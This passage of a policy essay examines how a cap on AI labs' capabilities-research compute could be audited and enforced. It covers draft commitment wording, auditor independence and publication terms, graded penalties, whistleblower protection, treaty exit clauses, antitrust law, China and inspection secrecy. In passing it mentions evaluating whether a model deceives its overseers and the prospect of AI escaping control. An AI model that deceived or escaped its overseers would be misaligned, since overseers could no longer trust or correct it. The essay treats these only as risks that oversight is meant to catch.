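An input commitment in terms that CFIUS might accept would look more like this:

> From 1 February 2027, the company shall use no more than 15 per cent of its H100-equivalent hours in any two-week period for capabilities R&D, as defined in Annex B. Annex A lists every chip that the company owns, rents or otherwise controls, and the company shall update it within seven days of any change.

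The word "shall" creates a duty, the two annexes define what counts, and the dates establish when the auditor should start checking. OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge was so hard to assess because it had none of these except a baseline date.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the text doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) traces the idea of placing outside experts inside AI companies to the IAEA's inspectors, but a nuclear plant doesn't choose its inspectors. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei compares the experts to US bank supervisors, who have desks inside the largest banks but work for the government.

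An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract or continued access has a reason to go easy on it. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that most AI evaluators are small non-profits, while the companies they assess are among the most valuable in the world. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the evaluators lack a viable business model and that nobody has settled who should pay them.

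One solution is for every company under the commitment to pay a levy, in proportion to its chips, to a public body that appoints the auditors for fixed terms. A company could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, but could not choose the replacement or end the contract early. The levy would be small, since seven people could review 30 projects every fortnight. Finding a public body with enough technical staff would be harder than paying for the audits.

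### What the auditor may publish

In September 2026 Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

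Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while they got to know its models. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

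Companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who works at one laboratory and later at a rival could carry valuable methods between them. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But a company's secrets and the evidence about a model's risks are often the same information. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

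A company can influence a report without a veto. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

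On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

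thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) It reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

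Apollo's right to report a refusal is worth copying, because readers can then infer that there was no refusal if none is reported. A compute auditor could also avoid much of the dispute over what to publish, because the main result of its audit is a number, whereas judging whether a model deceives its overseers may require publishing evidence from the model's training. The contract could list what the auditor will always publish: whether the company stayed under its cap, the share it used, the error rate, and any discrepancies or refusals. The company could ask for redactions only in the descriptions of individual projects.

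### False reports and graded penalties

A company should also be liable for what it tells the auditor. Investors in a listed company can sue over false statements, which is one reason to put compute figures in financial filings, as Dean and Larsen suggest. But a statement has to be specific enough to prove false, such as "we used 14 per cent of our compute for capabilities R&D" rather than "we maintain robust controls". According to *Incumbent Advantage*, on the blog AI Central, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is already investigating several AI companies' disclosures and how they contain their models.

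If the only penalty is severe, officials will hesitate to use it on a company that made a bookkeeping mistake. Most of the errors that HMRC found in British claims for research tax relief were probably honest. A graded scale of penalties avoids this problem. For a 15 per cent cap, it might look like this.

| What the auditor finds | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An error that leaves the company under its cap | The company corrects the report within 14 days |
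| Compute use above the cap | The company loses three times the excess from its next allowance |
| No access to records for more than two days | Capabilities R&D stops until the auditor has them |
| A deliberately false report or hidden chips | A large fine, personal liability for the executive who signed, and no large training runs for a year |

The deduction is three times the excess to satisfy the deterrence condition. If the company lost only the excess, it would just be borrowing hours from the next fortnight. If the auditor catches 47 per cent of breaches, the deduction has to be more than 2.1 times the excess. The company with a million H100-equivalents has a cap of 50.4 million GPU-hours a fortnight. If it used 17 per cent of its compute instead of 15, it would exceed the cap by 6.7 million hours and lose 20.2 million from the next fortnight, leaving it 30.2 million. The deduction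 deters a breach only if the company values later hours about as much as current ones. A company close to a breakthrough might give up three hours later for one now.

The consequences should also follow automatically. If officials have to negotiate a penalty after each breach, the company will argue that this breach was different, and the government may have other reasons to keep the company happy.

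### Protecting people who report a breach

OpenAI's old agreements with departing staff put their equity at risk if they criticised the company. A newer dispute involves current staff. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who, a spokesperson said, had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right.

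A well-drafted commitment would reduce such disputes by naming the auditors and stating that employees may show them any record about compute without asking permission. The company could still punish an employee who passed the same record to a competitor. If it dismissed someone within, say, a year of a conversation with the auditors, it would have to show that it had another reason. The auditors would also have to be free to speak to any employee, because if the company chose whom they met, the protection would do little for the people most likely to need it.

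### Loosening the limit, or leaving

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause, and it needed no one's consent to do so. If a company can drop a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient, others can't base their plans on it. Requiring notice before withdrawal helps, but a commitment with no way out will attract few signatories, and they may break it when circumstances change.

Finke examined the exit terms of several treaties on arms and the environment and found that none stated what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. They mostly set out how one member could leave.

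| Treaty | Duration | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least about 14 years | Two years' notice, no reason needed, and the treaty then ended for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Notice, citing "extraordinary events" |
| START (nuclear arms), 1991 | 15 years, with a five-year extension | Six months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" |

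Members used most of these exits. Japan gave notice under the naval treaty, the United States left the missile treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many governments still don't accept North Korea's withdrawal as valid, so even a written exit clause doesn't prevent disputes over whether a member has left.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement for AI. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for loosening the compute limit. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

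He chose this approach because each simple rule for loosening the limit has a flaw. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers can prepare in advance to expand as soon as it arrives. Members could wait for experts to agree that AI had become safe, but governments may not accept the experts' judgement. They could also wait for a period without serious accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. Safe operation under the limit is also weak evidence of what would happen without it.

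The four-month notice period is based on how fast a country outside the agreement could catch up. According to Epoch AI's data, the quickest a frontier data centre can be built is around four months, so a member that saw a rival start building could leave in time to stay ahead. The same period is less reassuring to members worried about each other, because a government that already has 100,000 H100s could start a 10²⁶ FLOP run on the day its notice expired and finish it a month later. Members would want inspections to continue throughout the notice period, and perhaps a duty to return to the agreed limit in stages.

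A fixed limit in FLOP would also become looser in effect over five years as algorithms improved. If they improved by a factor of 3 each year, the limit would be 243 times looser by the end. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under such a limit, but the members would then need a rule for tightening it as well as one for loosening it, and they would have to agree on both before signing.

### Agreements between competitors

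US antitrust law may prevent AI companies from making this kind of commitment to one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts judge most collaborations by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, including bare agreements between competitors to restrict output, as illegal per se, whatever their effects. Good intentions are unlikely to make such an agreement legal. A court might well regard a joint cap on capabilities R&D as an agreement to restrict output, whereas a joint investment in safety research, with each company deciding its own timetable, looks much safer legally.

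Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the companies had made their legal position harder to defend by describing their aim as slowing down, because economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law allows restrictions necessary to a legitimate collaboration. One warning comes from the car industry, where European manufacturers working together on technology to reduce emissions agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

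Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, thinks legitimate cooperation on safety is already legal, and that Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any company with a concern.

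OpenAI takes a similar view of its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control over AI. None of this settles whether rivals may agree to limit their compute. A 2014 government statement reassured companies that they could share technical details of cyberattacks, but it distinguished those details from information about output, costs and strategy. A fortnightly report on how much compute each company uses for research is closer to the second kind.

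A cap set by Congress would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with its rivals. It could also send its figures to a government auditor without showing them to competitors. Until Congress sets a cap, a company can still limit itself if it makes the decision independently. A promise that takes effect only when competitors make the same one is riskier, but it is the kind companies are most willing to make.

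### China and the charge of self-dealing

Opponents of pacing fear that China would overtake the United States. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. If US developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers at full speed, the lead would last 14 months, and probably somewhat longer because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. A US cap could therefore last about a year without China's cooperation, but not five years.

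Amodei would like China to accept a limit too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes an essay in which he argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing AI's self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left both sides with a deterrent. He thinks this limit would be harder to negotiate than a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.

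The two governments could start with a smaller promise. War on the Rocks, a site on defence and strategy, discusses an agreement under which each would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. This would give each side some protection from surprise. But if a large enough lead could bring lasting dominance, the leading country would have little reason to give even this warning.

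Another objection is that the companies asking for rules want to write them. AI Central argues in a blog post that all six signatories of the White House accord already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so a law based on the accord would cost them almost nothing, while smaller developers would have to pay to build all this from scratch. Smaller companies had already complained in August, after the government met the largest AI companies about rules for frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

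The charge is weaker against a cap on research compute, which would burden the leading companies far more than a board committee does. But a cap could still protect them by making it harder for anyone to catch up. The remedy is to exempt a fixed amount of compute. Suppose each company may use its first 20,000 H100-equivalents for anything and up to 15 per cent of the rest for capabilities R&D. A company with a million chips could then use 167,000 for research, 11 per cent more than the 150,000 it would get without the exemption. A rival with 50,000 chips could use 24,500 instead of 7,500, more than three times as many. The rule would have to treat companies under common control as one, or the largest would split themselves up to claim the exemption many times.

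### Inspections that expose secrets

War on the Rocks draws on work by political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why states rarely agree to limit arms. A state wants enough access to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Missile silos are large, fixed and visible from above. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell the difference also learns trade secrets. An AI data centre is as visible as a silo, but, as with a fermenter, an inspector would have to look closely to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

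The best reply is to design checks that reveal only whether the inspected state complied, and to let that state confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. Sealed evaluation areas and network taps that release only hashes are meant to do this, but War on the Rocks calls it conjecture that they would work against a state. Even narrow results can give away information as they accumulate. For example, a rival could store a year of fortnightly totals and analyse them again later with better AI. Deleting the data after each check would reduce this risk, but would also destroy evidence the parties might need in a later dispute.

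More inspection therefore gives more certainty but has greater drawbacks, and someone has to decide how much is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would need inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and those visits could also be cover for spying. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

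Neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a seismologist. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. An expert could calculate these odds but could not say whether 14 per cent was enough. That depended on how much damage a missed test would do, what else each side's intelligence services could see, and how many secrets the Soviet Union would lose with each extra visit.

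Engineers can calculate that after 10,000 checks without a failure, up to about 300 of a country's million H100s could still be doing undeclared work. Political leaders have to decide whether they can accept that much doubt, and whether insisting on less would leave them with no agreement.
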